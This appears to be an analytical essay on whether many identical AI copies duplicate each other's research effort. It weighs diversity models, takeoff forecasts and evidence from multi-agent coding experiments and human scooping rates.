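The agents on a team take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none can find a better solution. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten agents with the highest individual scores to a team of ten picked at random. The table gives their results from one run, with a row added for ten copies of the best agent.

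| Team | Average individual score | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of the best agent | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| The ten best agents | 87.1 | 93.2 |
| Ten random agents | 85.6 | 94.7 |

Over 50 trials, the ten best averaged 92.56 and the random teams averaged 94.53. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment with teams of nine on 1,000 random rings (*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, 2019), and the random team won on 97.6 per cent of the rings.

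Copies add nothing because the second copy starts where its own three steps have just failed, tries the same three steps and stops. A millionth copy would do the same, so λ is zero.

The other two rows follow from simple probability. A point traps an agent if its value is higher than those of the three points the agent can check from there. Since the values are random, each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, so about a quarter of all points are traps. A team with $m$ different step lengths is trapped at only one point in $m+1$. Ten random agents usually have 11 or 12 different step lengths, so roughly one point in twelve traps the team. The best agents have fewer different step lengths, because the same ones tend to do well on a given ring. On one of the rings that Grim and colleagues list, all nine of the best agents have the step lengths 4 and 12.

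Hong and Page's paper became famous because a random team narrowly beat a team of the best agents, but the larger gap in the table is more relevant to copies. The ten best agents were much alike, but they scored 5.9 points more than ten copies of the single best agent. Choosing agents at random added only another 1.5 points, so a small amount of variety provided most of the benefit in this model.

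### Objections to the ring

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as the logic behind the simulation. Roughly, drawing enough agents from a pool and keeping the best yields copies of the single best agent, which sometimes fails to find the highest value. A large enough random group contains every kind of agent and always finds it.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacks both the theorem and the simulation. She gives a counterexample to the theorem with four points and three agents. The theorem fails there because two points have equal values and the agents can pass back and forth between them. Requiring all values to differ repairs the theorem, but in her view leaves it trivial. Its premises imply that one agent can fail, that all the agents together cannot fail, and that copies of an agent do no better than one. It follows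 immediately that the whole collection beats copies of the best agent. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes the same complaint and offers a rival theorem, which gives the two groups different properties so that ability beats diversity.

Thompson also objected that the theorem had nothing to do with hiring people. With six kinds of agent, for example, the theorem would compare fifty agents drawn at random with the best fifty out of perhaps 10,000, and those best fifty would all be identical. An employer would need many copies of the same person to choose from. AI developers do have many copies of the same model, so this objection doesn't apply when the workers are copies of an AI model.

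Another of her objections applies directly to AI copies. She argues that assuming many copies perform exactly like one rules out "an intelligent division of work". She writes that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people probably would not. But language models can follow instructions, so a manager could assign each copy a different wall.

Several philosophers have defended Hong and Page. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though he values her discussion of randomness. Thompson had found that teams chosen to be as different as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the typical random team, and concluded that randomness explained their result. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*,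 argues that diversity explains it and that the dispute shows a need for clearer measures of diversity. The original measure rates the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as maximally different, although they contain the same three steps. Grim and colleagues add that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones.

These defences concern varied teams. They don't support the assumption that copies are useless, which Hong and Page built into the model. The ring is also a poor guide to how variety and ability trade off in real research. Grim and colleagues point out that the best agent on a random ring is merely lucky, and its step lengths don't predict how it would do on another ring. When they made neighbouring points have similar values, success carried over from one ring to the next, and teams of the best agents usually beat more varied ones. A capable AI model also does well on many related problems,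 so the smoother rings may resemble its work more closely. But even those winning teams were made up of different agents, not copies. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from its own replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably predict when.

If copies can vary their approach, the result for identical agents no longer holds. A developer could give ten copies the step lists of ten random agents, and they would score 94.7, the same as those agents. If it instead told each copy to check a different 200 points, the team would always find the highest value on the ring. Research has no complete list of points to divide up, however, and Hong and Page's most general observation, that a team gets stuck only where every member gets stuck, still applies to copies. Copies with varied instructions would get stuck at the model's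 blind spots. On the ring, a model that could use all 12 step lengths would get stuck at one point in 13. If its training had left it unable to use six of them, it would get stuck at one point in seven, whatever its instructions.

### Whether insights must come one at a time

Liang (2026) makes a more extreme claim in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, that extra copies can't speed up original insight at all. In this view, each breakthrough depends on understanding the last, so a thousand copies would reach the next one no sooner than one copy would. Better tools and more workers can speed up only the routine work between breakthroughs.

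The mathematical model behind this claim is about people directing AI. A task consists of $E$ decisions, and a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, and also spends time checking the work, correcting mistakes and dividing up the task. Liang assumes that all of this grows in proportion to the size of the task, so total human effort is

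$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where the three constants are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. Better AI can lower the constants, but as long as any of the terms is above zero, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Liang says openly that this proportionality comes from the assumptions.

To apply the model to AI that improves itself, Liang reinterprets $H$ as the serial thinking of the AI system or its human overseers, and concludes that more instances would not help produce new architectures, training methods or theories. That conclusion does not follow from the equation, which adds up effort without specifying whether several minds could share it. The model even treats the decisions as approximately independent, which would make them easier to share. It also explicitly excludes AI that acts on its own goals without human specification, so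 it was not built for fully automated research.

Elsewhere in the paper, Liang does model a team, and there the novel work is divided among its members. If $n$ people share the task, the time it takes is

$$T = \frac{cE}{n} + \beta n + \gamma n \tau$$

where $c$ is the effort per decision, including the novel ones, and the other two terms are the costs of coordinating people and combining their output. With Liang's values for a team without AI and a task of 5,000 decisions, one person takes about 5,000 units of time and a hundred people take 100. Fifty times faster is a long way from no help at all. What limits the team in this equation is coordination, and nothing in it forces insights to come one at a time.

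The claim that insight is serial is therefore an assumption that needs support from outside the model. Liang cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that if parallel effort helped, laboratories would already have moved thousands of researchers onto their hardest problems. But laboratories may have held back because good researchers are scarce, which would not be true of AI copies, or because they lack the compute for more experiments. Liang also supposes that about a tenth of scientific work is serial insight, which would limit any speed-up from faster routine work to tenfold. This matches a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years, but the match is weak evidence because the one-tenth figure is not a measurement.

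Even if insight is largely serial, people would also have to wait for each step, so this would not show that copies do worse than people. It would not prevent a fast takeoff either. Liang accepts that a system thinking 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of insights in a few days.

The need to reach insights in sequence would slow identical copies more than a varied population if the copies were more likely to get stuck at some step. Suppose a line of research needs ten insights in order, with no way around any of them, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being a blind spot for the model. The copies would then complete only 35 per cent of such lines ($0.9^{10}$), however many ran and however fast they thought. A varied population with a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck at each step would complete 90 per cent.

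## The case that sameness costs little

People who expect a fast takeoff rarely deny that copies of one model think alike. They compare the copies with the people a company could hire, who also have failings. They also point out that a developer with too many similar copies could run fewer of them at higher speed.

### Ava and her copies

In 2025 the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini posted on the Effective Altruism Forum about a paper he had written with Davidson. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis that technology will progress rapidly once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The paper uses an exponent γ (gamma) to relate the number of AI researchers $N$ to effective compute $E$:

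$$N \propto E^{\gamma}$$

By default γ is 1, so doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers. If γ were 0.5, doubling their number would take four times as much effective compute.

A commenter objected that doubling ChatGPT's thinking time or training time doesn't make its results twice as good, because steady gains in accuracy take exponentially more compute. The commenter also thought running two AI systems was nothing like hiring two researchers, because each AI is "an identical clone", while people bring new ideas, training and backgrounds.

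Kirk-Giannini replied that accuracy was the wrong comparison, because a developer would copy an AI researcher to work on many tasks in parallel, not to do one task more accurately. But he liked the comparison with cloning. Suppose a top laboratory employs a talented machine-learning researcher called Ava and has a machine that can duplicate her. Would $n$ copies of Ava contribute more research, weighted by quality, than $n$ newly hired engineers? The copies would start with no ideas or training that Ava lacked, but they could retrain and think of new ideas, as engineers can. New hires come from a limited pool of talent, so the more the laboratory hires, the further their average ability falls below Ava's. He accepted that the definition of γ did not require it to be 1, but was confident that it was close.

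The commenter agreed that duplicating Ava a couple of times would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. A large software company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", with her biases and blind spots entrenched throughout. The commenter thought science usually advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement, rarely through a single genius.

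Diminishing returns are compatible with a γ of 1, because λ already accounts for them. If labour in Forethought's law of motion grew as $S^{\gamma}$ instead of in proportion to $S$, the returns to software R&D would be

$$r = \frac{\gamma\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

Lowering γ by a tenth therefore has the same effect as lowering λ by a tenth. To show that γ is below 1, the commenter would need to argue that returns diminish faster for Avas than for ordinary recruits.

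The commenter also asked whether five instances of ChatGPT would produce final ideas five times as good as one instance's. Neither five instances nor five people would. If the value of ideas follows an exponential distribution, the expected value of the best of five independent ideas is 2.3 times that of a single idea, whoever thinks of them. Copies do worse than people by this measure only if their ideas are more alike.

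Kirk-Giannini's case depends more heavily on Ava's ability to retrain. In another online argument, about copying the mathematician John von Neumann, a sceptic said that identical copies would be of little use until they had learned different specialities. Someone replied that a few years' delay would make little difference. Copies that think 50 times as fast as people could fit two years of study into about two weeks. But Ava and von Neumann can retrain because human brains change as they learn, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works. The commenter suspected Kirk-Giannini of assuming that AI would stop behaving like today's language models and become more like a "little guy in the computer". If copies can learn only by adding to their working memory, they may not diverge as much as a group of Avas would.

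Other models also set γ to 1, though they don't use the symbol. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a common version in which AI labour equals compute multiplied by the AI's efficiency. He regards it as something of a lower bound on progress, because the AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent. A developer facing a low γ might therefore improve its researchers instead of adding more, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a limit to this. In its model, the number of automated researchers grows as the level of AI technology to the power η (eta), which plays much the same role as γ. Progress can't keep accelerating unless λη is greater than β, even if the AI becomes much more capable, because a fixed population of researchers eventually falls behind as ideas get harder to find.

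### Weaker recruits, rising salaries and secrets

Davidson had already argued that λ might be higher for AI than for people. In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Kannegieter gave five reasons why an earlier model of Davidson's predicted advanced AI too soon, including that its parallelization penalty was too light. Kannegieter calculated that a much heavier penalty would delay full automation by five years. A reader using other settings lowered the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 and found a delay of two or three years.

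Davidson conceded that his penalty might still be too light, but gave two reasons for caution about the human evidence. The first was that when a field receives more money, employers compete for researchers and salaries rise. If spending quadruples and salaries double, the field gets only twice as many people. Comparing progress with spending would then make the parallelization penalty look heavier than it is. AI developers don't pay salaries to their copies, so this doesn't apply to them. Epoch's estimate for computer vision also avoids the problem, because it is based on the number of researchers instead of spending.

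His second reason was talent dilution, which also affects estimates based on headcount. If a field hires its best people first, and the $i$-th best person does $i^{-\theta}$ times as much work as the best, the total work of $n$ people grows roughly as $n^{1-\theta}$. If θ (theta) is 0.2, the weakest researcher in a field is 13 per cent less productive than the weakest in a field half the size. The hundred best people together do about as much as 49 copies of the best one, before any losses from duplication or communication.

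To compare people with copies, let $\lambda_0$ be the exponent for a varied group of researchers who are all equally able. Talent dilution lowers the human exponent to $(1-\theta)\lambda_0$. Copies avoid that loss, but their sameness may lower their exponent to $h\lambda_0$, where $h$ is 1 if sameness costs nothing and smaller if it leads to extra duplication. Then

$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{copies}}}{\lambda_{\text{people}}} = \frac{h}{1-\theta}$$

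If θ is 0.2 and the human λ is 0.6, then $\lambda_0$ is 0.75. The table gives the resulting λ for copies.

| Cost of sameness | $h$ | λ for copies | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.75 | Lighter penalty |
| Equal to the cost of talent dilution | 0.8 | 0.6 | Same penalty |
| Twice as large | 0.6 | 0.45 | Heavier penalty |

Nobody has measured $h$ or θ for AI research, so replacing people with copies could raise or lower λ. In the Ava example, γ measures the ratio in this formula. For γ to be 1, the loss from sameness only has to be about as large as the loss from talent dilution, so the copies can be less varied than people. Takeoff models that use a human λ for AI copies also assume that these two losses are about equal.

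The human loss may be smaller than this suggests. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland note that the best researchers matter more than the typical ones, and that a laboratory might gain little from having more of the best. If a few people choose its research directions and everyone else carries them out, replacing everyone else with Avas would improve the execution but might not improve the directions. A less able recruit may also know something that Ava doesn't.

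Human researchers also repeat work because rival companies keep their failures secret. Copies inside one laboratory could all read a complete record of its experiments, including the failed ones. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. That figure already includes some benefit from better coordination and from sharing "state" (what a copy has in its working memory), as well as a factor of three for working around the clock.

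In the discussion of Kannegieter's review, one participant pointed out that Microsoft and Google wouldn't merge their AI "hive minds", so rival companies would keep pursuing the same goals. Within one company, the copies have a smaller advantage over human employees, who may already share their results. Copies that read the same record may also become more alike in what they try next.

### Fewer copies at higher speed

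Davidson also told Kannegieter that a heavy parallelization penalty would make fast AI researchers more valuable. A human laboratory has to hire more people to get more thinking done, but an AI developer can either run more copies or run each copy faster. Another reader of the review gave the example of AI taking over coding. If coding was half of the work, the same people could do research twice as fast without adding people who might get in their way.

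Suppose a developer can afford a total amount of thinking $K$, divided among $N$ copies that each think at speed $s$, so that $Ns = K$. The penalty applies only to the number of copies, so their effective labour is

$$N^{\lambda}s = K N^{\lambda-1}$$

When λ is below 1, running fewer, faster copies increases effective labour. A developer that runs a quarter as many copies, each four times as fast, multiplies its effective labour by $4^{1-\lambda}$, which is 1.7 at a λ of 0.6 and 2.6 at a λ of 0.3. Davidson therefore believed that a heavy penalty would make the jump in progress larger when human-level AI arrived. If sameness makes the penalty heavier, the developer has more reason to run fewer, faster copies.

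*How large of an army could you make*, an essay on the first human-level AI systems, illustrates why research benefits from speed. A billion people with one second each to solve a mathematics olympiad problem would have no chance, while one person with a billion seconds, or about 31 years, should find it easy.

A forecast of rapid progress may depend little on the number of copies. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with 200,000 AI workers instead of 4,000 people. They treat the increase roughly as if λ were 0.3, so 50 times as many workers count as only 3.2 times as many. Greenblatt's best guess is still that the company would make progress about 20 times as fast, because its workers are also much faster and all as good as the best human researchers.

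But the essay also assumes that developers have solved the problem of cognitive diversity. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that AIs could match any individual human researcher and still do worse than a human group because they miss the best ideas. Running fewer, faster copies would reduce duplicated effort, but those copies would still have the same blind spots.

Hardware also limits how much faster a developer can make each copy by running fewer of them. A language model must do some of the calculations for each token in sequence. *How large of an army could you make* estimated how long this would take for Chinchilla, a 2022 model from Google DeepMind. If the processor's clock speed were the only limit, each token would take about 0.002 milliseconds. With realistic delays, such as moving data between parts of the hardware, the estimate rose to 0.7 milliseconds. That is still about a thousand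 times as fast as a person types, although a model may need to write a great deal of text to do what a person does with a moment's thought. The figures are old, but they show that practical speeds can fall far below the theoretical limit.

Higher speed may also use more compute for the same amount of thinking, because chips often work more efficiently when they process text for many copies together. Suppose that making a copy $s$ times as fast takes $s^c$ times as much compute. With a fixed compute budget $B$, effective labour is then

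$$B^{\lambda}s^{1-c\lambda}$$

Running copies faster is better than running more of them as long as $c$ is less than $1/\lambda$. That limit is about 1.7 when $\lambda$ is 0.6 and 2.5 when $\lambda$ is 0.4. A heavier parallelization penalty therefore favors speed over a wider range of $c$, but above the limit even a developer with very similar copies would do better to run more of them.

Fast copies also have to wait for experiments. Suppose a person needs 30 days of thinking and 7 days of computer time to complete a project. A copy that thinks 30 times as fast would finish in 8 days instead of 37, which is less than five times as fast. No increase in thinking speed could bring the total below 7 days. Ord makes a similar point about the whole feedback loop. He calls the time from one AI system to its improved successor the "generation time", and he expects faster-than-exponential progress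 to end when developers can't shorten it any further.

A copy could work on other projects while it waits, but those need experiments too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of research compute. If it can't, self-improvement fizzles out even if the AI researchers keep getting faster.

The copies might try to get around this by running smaller experiments. In a LessWrong discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one participant argued that below a certain size, an experiment ten times smaller might teach researchers only a tenth as much. For example, it may not have been possible to develop reasoning models through experiments on models as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. But the participant thought a developer might plausibly make faster progress by building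 its most advanced models at a smaller scale, because it could then run more experiments.

If experiments take up most of the research time, faster thinking is a poor substitute for more researchers. The developer gains more from running several experiments at once, provided it has enough chips and the experiments test different ideas. Sameness would then matter again, because a few fast copies with similar tastes might use the chips for similar experiments.

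### A model trained on many people's writing

Copies of an AI model may also have more variety to draw on than copies of Ava would. In an informal online exchange, a sceptic argued that each person learns from a tiny, unique part of the available information, while copies of an AI have all learned from nearly the same data. The sceptic expected many copies to be no more creative than one AI that could handle more work. The other participant replied that a million copies of himself could still get a lot done, and that a model trained on data from billions of people might contain all their different ways of thinking. The copies could diverge further if each had its own memory and worked on a different part of the problem.

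The search model supports this argument if each copy draws on the full range of human approaches. In the example with two schools of thought, copies of a generalist model covered almost as many research directions as a mixed group of specialists. A company of Avas would lack any approach Ava didn't know, but each copy of a language model might know approaches from both schools.

But a model that has learned many approaches won't necessarily use them equally often. After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further to produce answers that score well by some measure. This may favour whichever approach scores best on average. Suppose a model is equally likely to use any of ten approaches, and each round of further training multiplies the odds that it uses the highest-scoring one by 1.5. After ten rounds, it uses that approach about 86 per cent of the time and each of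 the others about 1.5 per cent of the time.

A hundred copies of this model would still use about eight of the ten approaches between them, although most would use the same one. Assigning approaches to copies would reduce the duplication, but further training might turn some approaches into blind spots.

Experiments can test how much variety different instructions produce, but no instruction can recover approaches missing from the training data. Some methods that scientists learn by working beside one another may be missing because nobody ever wrote them down.

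## Evidence on how often copies duplicate each other's work

An experimenter could measure how much duplicated effort lowers λ by putting one copy on a research problem, then ten, then a hundred, and counting the different useful results each time. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to this with teams of up to 15. Most of the other evidence is anecdotes about copies duplicating work, or counts of similar ideas. Both are hard to interpret without knowing how often people repeat each other's work.

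### Two copies, one change

Zhang and colleagues studied systems in which several copies of a model try to improve a program over many hours, guided by an automatic score. In one system, CORAL, the copies choose their own experiments and share notes and results. In one run, four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, split into two groups called islands, rewrote libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in assembly language. They made 290 scored attempts.

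Almost three hours into the run, copy A made the program reject a certain kind of invalid name, which raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42. Copy B started from A's improved version, and both then chose to add a check for duplicate attribute names. A submitted its change and scored 8.74. Two minutes later, B submitted a nearly identical change and got the same score. Both had written a helper function with the same name and called it at the same point in the program.

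B had read the shared log only at the start of its session, before A submitted anything. Afterwards both copies noticed the overlap, and both picked the same gap to fill next. B posted a note claiming it, but A had last checked the notes before that and went ahead. Both scored 9.79. Within 13 minutes, both copies had built the same two features. Zhang and colleagues conclude that copies can learn from shared notes what others have finished, but not reliably what they are about to try.

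For those 13 minutes, two copies achieved no more than one would have alone, which corresponds to a λ of zero. This wasn't visible in CORAL's records, because the system compares each attempt with the version it started from and so marked B's repeats as improvements. Anyone who estimated λ by counting successful experiments inside an AI company could also mistake repeated work for progress.

Something similar happened in a CORAL run that built a compiler for the programming language Lua. The leading version had lost a useful feature. One copy found an old note about the feature and restored it, which raised the best score from 88.46 to 89.01. Two other copies then restored the same feature and also reached 89.01.

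In SLA, Zhang and colleagues' own system, one copy acts as an Advisor. It reads a summary of everything tried so far and gives each of the other copies, the Workers, a specific experiment. With the same token budget, SLA scored 31.33 on libexpat and CORAL scored 12.08. The paper reports only one run of each, and the systems also differ in other ways. For example, SLA's copies start every session afresh, while CORAL's continue one long conversation.

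To see what the Advisor's assignments contributed, Zhang and colleagues continued SLA runs from saved points but withheld the assignments from the Workers. In one round, the Advisor proposed three different tasks, but the three Workers all added code to decode the same kind of special character, and none improved the score. The Workers in the other two runs also converged on a single feature. Later in the first run, two Workers submitted files that were identical except for one label.

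Withholding the assignments reduced progress by between 11 and 84 per cent, depending on the task and the starting point. Duplication alone can't explain the largest losses, because three Workers who do exactly the same thing should still make about a third as much progress as three who do different things, a loss of 67 per cent. The Advisor was probably also choosing better experiments than the Workers would have, though with three runs per setting some of the difference may be chance. Zhang and colleagues say that their examples don't measure how often Workers duplicate each other or how much that slows progress.

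They also varied the number of Workers, which allows a rough calculation of λ. The task was an Anthropic exercise to make a program finish in as few processor cycles as possible, and each team could use a billion tokens. In the table, the number of Workers raised to the power λ gives the reduction in time.

| Workers | Hours to use all the tokens | Times as fast as one Worker | λ | Cycles after a quarter of the tokens | Cycles at the end |
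|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 1 | – | 1,151 | 1,109 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 0.84 | 1,149 | 1,112 |
| 7 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 0.86 | 1,488 | 1,113 |
| 15 | 14.8 | 6.6 | 0.70 | 1,325 | 1,107 |

All four teams ended up with almost equally good programs, so 15 Workers did the work of one in less than a sixth of the time. That gives a λ of 0.7, a little above Forethought's 0.6. The 15 Workers must have fallen short of a fifteenfold speedup because they spent some of the time waiting or worked more slowly, not because they duplicated effort. If they had all worked without interruption at one Worker's usual speed, they would have used up the tokens in a fifteenth of the time, even if they had all written the same thing.

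Duplication would show up instead as a worse program for the same number of tokens. The larger teams had worse programs after a quarter of the budget but had caught up by the end. The duplication may have done little lasting harm, or the exercise may have had little room left for improvement, which gave the larger teams time to catch up with the single Worker. On four larger programming tasks, 15 Workers finished 7.3 times as fast as one on average, with better results on two tasks and worse on the other two. Most of these figures come from single runs, and results from a team of 15 are weak evidence of what would happen with 30,000.

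### Sixteen copies on one bug

How much copies get in each other's way can change completely within one project, as Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes. In early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, assigned 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The goal was for it to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system.

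The copies had no manager. Each claimed a task by writing a small file in a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. Usually a copy chose what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each copy could fix a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each copy moved on to compiling a different small open-source project.

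The copies got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it is a single large task. Every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini writes that having 16 copies didn't help.

He got the copies making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler he could trust. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the bug was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and further tests could narrow it down. Because the random selections differed, the copies could work on different bugs in different files. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux.

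Carlini didn't compare teams of different sizes, so his account doesn't provide a value for λ, but it suggests a value fairly close to 1 while there were plenty of separate tests to fix, and close to zero on the kernel. The copies had the same weights throughout, so sameness alone can't explain the drop. Sixteen human programmers who could see only one bug would have been stuck on it too, although they might have agreed sooner on who should fix it. GCC helped by dividing up the task, without making the copies any less alike.

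Carlini also observed a less visible kind of duplication. Code written by language models often repeats functions that already exist elsewhere in the program, so he assigned one copy to find and merge them. That copy's time was part of what it took to run the others, but a count of finished features would miss it.

### Counting different ideas

Programming tasks usually come with a list of things to fix. Research also requires coming up with ideas to try, and several studies have counted how often language models generate the same ones.

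Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics in their own field, such as how to make models more factual. They converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a similarity score above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea on the topic, where 1 is a complete match. Only 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5 per cent, were not duplicates.

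Getting 200 different ideas out of 4,000 corresponds to an average λ of about 0.64 ($4000^{0.64} \approx 200$), close to the value that Forethought uses. But the number of different ideas levelled off as the model went on, so λ was near zero by the end, and generating another 4,000 ideas would have added very few new ones.

The same study is better known for finding that reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, with average scores of 5.62 and 4.86. A model can score well on novelty and still repeat itself, because a reviewer who reads one idea can't tell that the model has already suggested it twenty times. Novelty scores for single ideas are poor evidence about a large population of copies. Ideas can also be different without being good. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out ideas from both sources, and scores fell more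 for the AI's ideas than for the human ones.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured repetition across a wider range of requests. They chose 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as for a motto or a product description, and had each of 25 models answer each request 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

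Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too easy a comparison for these scores, because two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when they express different ideas. When they looked only at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after the correction. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also says that the random pairs are only a reference for the scale. Neither group collected human answers to the same requests.

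False matches could have an even larger effect on the count of research ideas, because Si and colleagues compared each idea with every earlier one. If two different ideas had a 0.5 per cent chance of scoring above 0.8, independently of all other comparisons, a list of 4,000 ideas with no repeats would appear to contain only about 200 different ones, and the count would level off in the same way. Si and colleagues used different embedding software, and real comparisons are not independent, so this doesn't show that their model produced 4,000 different ideas. But small errors in the threshold could account for much of the apparent duplication.

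Even an accurate average similarity score can't be converted into a λ. If copies keep drawing from the same distribution, the average similarity between two answers stays about the same whether there are ten answers or ten thousand. In the search model, λ depends on how many rare ideas there are and how rare they are, and these barely affect the average similarity.

Schaeffer and colleagues got a clearer picture by labelling the ideas directly. They asked 15 models for metaphors about time and used Claude Fable 5 to label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. The 617 answers that gave a single metaphor used only 11 different comparisons, which corresponds to an average λ of about 0.37 ($617^{0.37} \approx 11$).

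This is lower than any of the values that forecasters use for researchers, but writing metaphors is very different from doing research, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. The answers also came from 15 different models, but the shape of the distribution, with one dominant choice and many rare ones, carries over to copies. *Artificial Hivemind* highlighted two groups of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. The labels show that the models also used other metaphors, though rarely, so not every other metaphor was a shared blind spot.

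### How often people repeat each other

In 2026, two papers submitted on the same day claimed to prove the same result, and both credited their core ideas to the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, submitted his paper three hours and 18 minutes after the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted theirs. Both papers claim to prove that an efficient form of unclonable encryption exists without the extra assumptions that earlier versions needed. This kind of encryption uses quantum physics to prevent an eavesdropper from turning one encrypted message into two readable ones. Neither paper has been peer reviewed.

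The groups were not fully independent. Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the open question at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month, so people had already chosen the problem for the model. The groups still duplicated each other's work despite using the model differently. Ragavan let it work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it, while Ananth and Sahai used a purpose-built system for proposing and criticising solutions.

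The solution may also have been easy to find. The first construction the model suggested to Ananth and Sahai was essentially one that the cryptographer Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published earlier that year. The new contribution was to prove that it was more secure than anyone had shown. Broadbent said that, in hindsight, this was an obvious thing to look into. A talented student might have thought of it too.

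As with CORAL, two efforts produced the same result. But magazines report coincidences because they are striking, and nobody knows how many other researchers gave the model open questions that month without duplicating anyone's work. People also made simultaneous discoveries long before AI, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Judging whether copies duplicate work more often than people do requires knowing how often people do it.

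mattsclancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to find out. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics. Of these, 63 per cent said that somebody else had published their result first at least once in their career, which scientists call being scooped. Only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If people were on average halfway through a project, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

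The rate appears to be much lower in patents. The United States used to hold a special proceeding when two inventors claimed the same invention. These proceedings led to 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014, equivalent to 0.02 per cent of the about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period.

The most detailed evidence comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They upload their results to a shared database, which keeps them hidden until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find teams that had independently finished the same structure before either result was public. There were 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the database, or about 5 per cent. Biologists estimated the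 chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent, but it was about 3 per cent.

If each race had produced only one useful result, the 67,297 projects would have yielded 65,629 different ones, a loss of 2.5 per cent. Doubling the number of projects would give each one twice as many others that it might duplicate. If that doubled the share lost, the number of different results would grow by a factor of 1.95, which corresponds to a λ of 0.96.

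Duplication on that scale is far too small to explain a human λ of 0.6, so most of the human penalty must come from other causes or from duplication that doesn't appear in the database. If it comes mostly from other causes, a λ estimated from people includes almost no penalty for duplicated work, and heavy duplication among copies would add to that penalty.

But these figures could miss much of the duplication among human researchers. Hill and Stein note that scooped teams often abandon their projects, and their main count covers only projects that both teams finished. It also leaves out failed approaches that several laboratories tried separately. Duplication is probably also more common on the most important projects. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most competitors, and Stein (2021) reports that the data on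 protein structures fit this prediction. If races are concentrated on the best projects, their share of the lost scientific value is larger than their share of the projects.

Structural biologists also have far more to choose from, with many thousands of molecules to study, while CORAL's four copies were all editing one program. Two people who edited the same program and only occasionally looked at each other's notes might also collide several times a day. But CORAL's copies collided even though they shared their notes, whereas 80 per cent of structural biologists in a survey by Hill and Stein said they rarely or never circulate results before journal publication.

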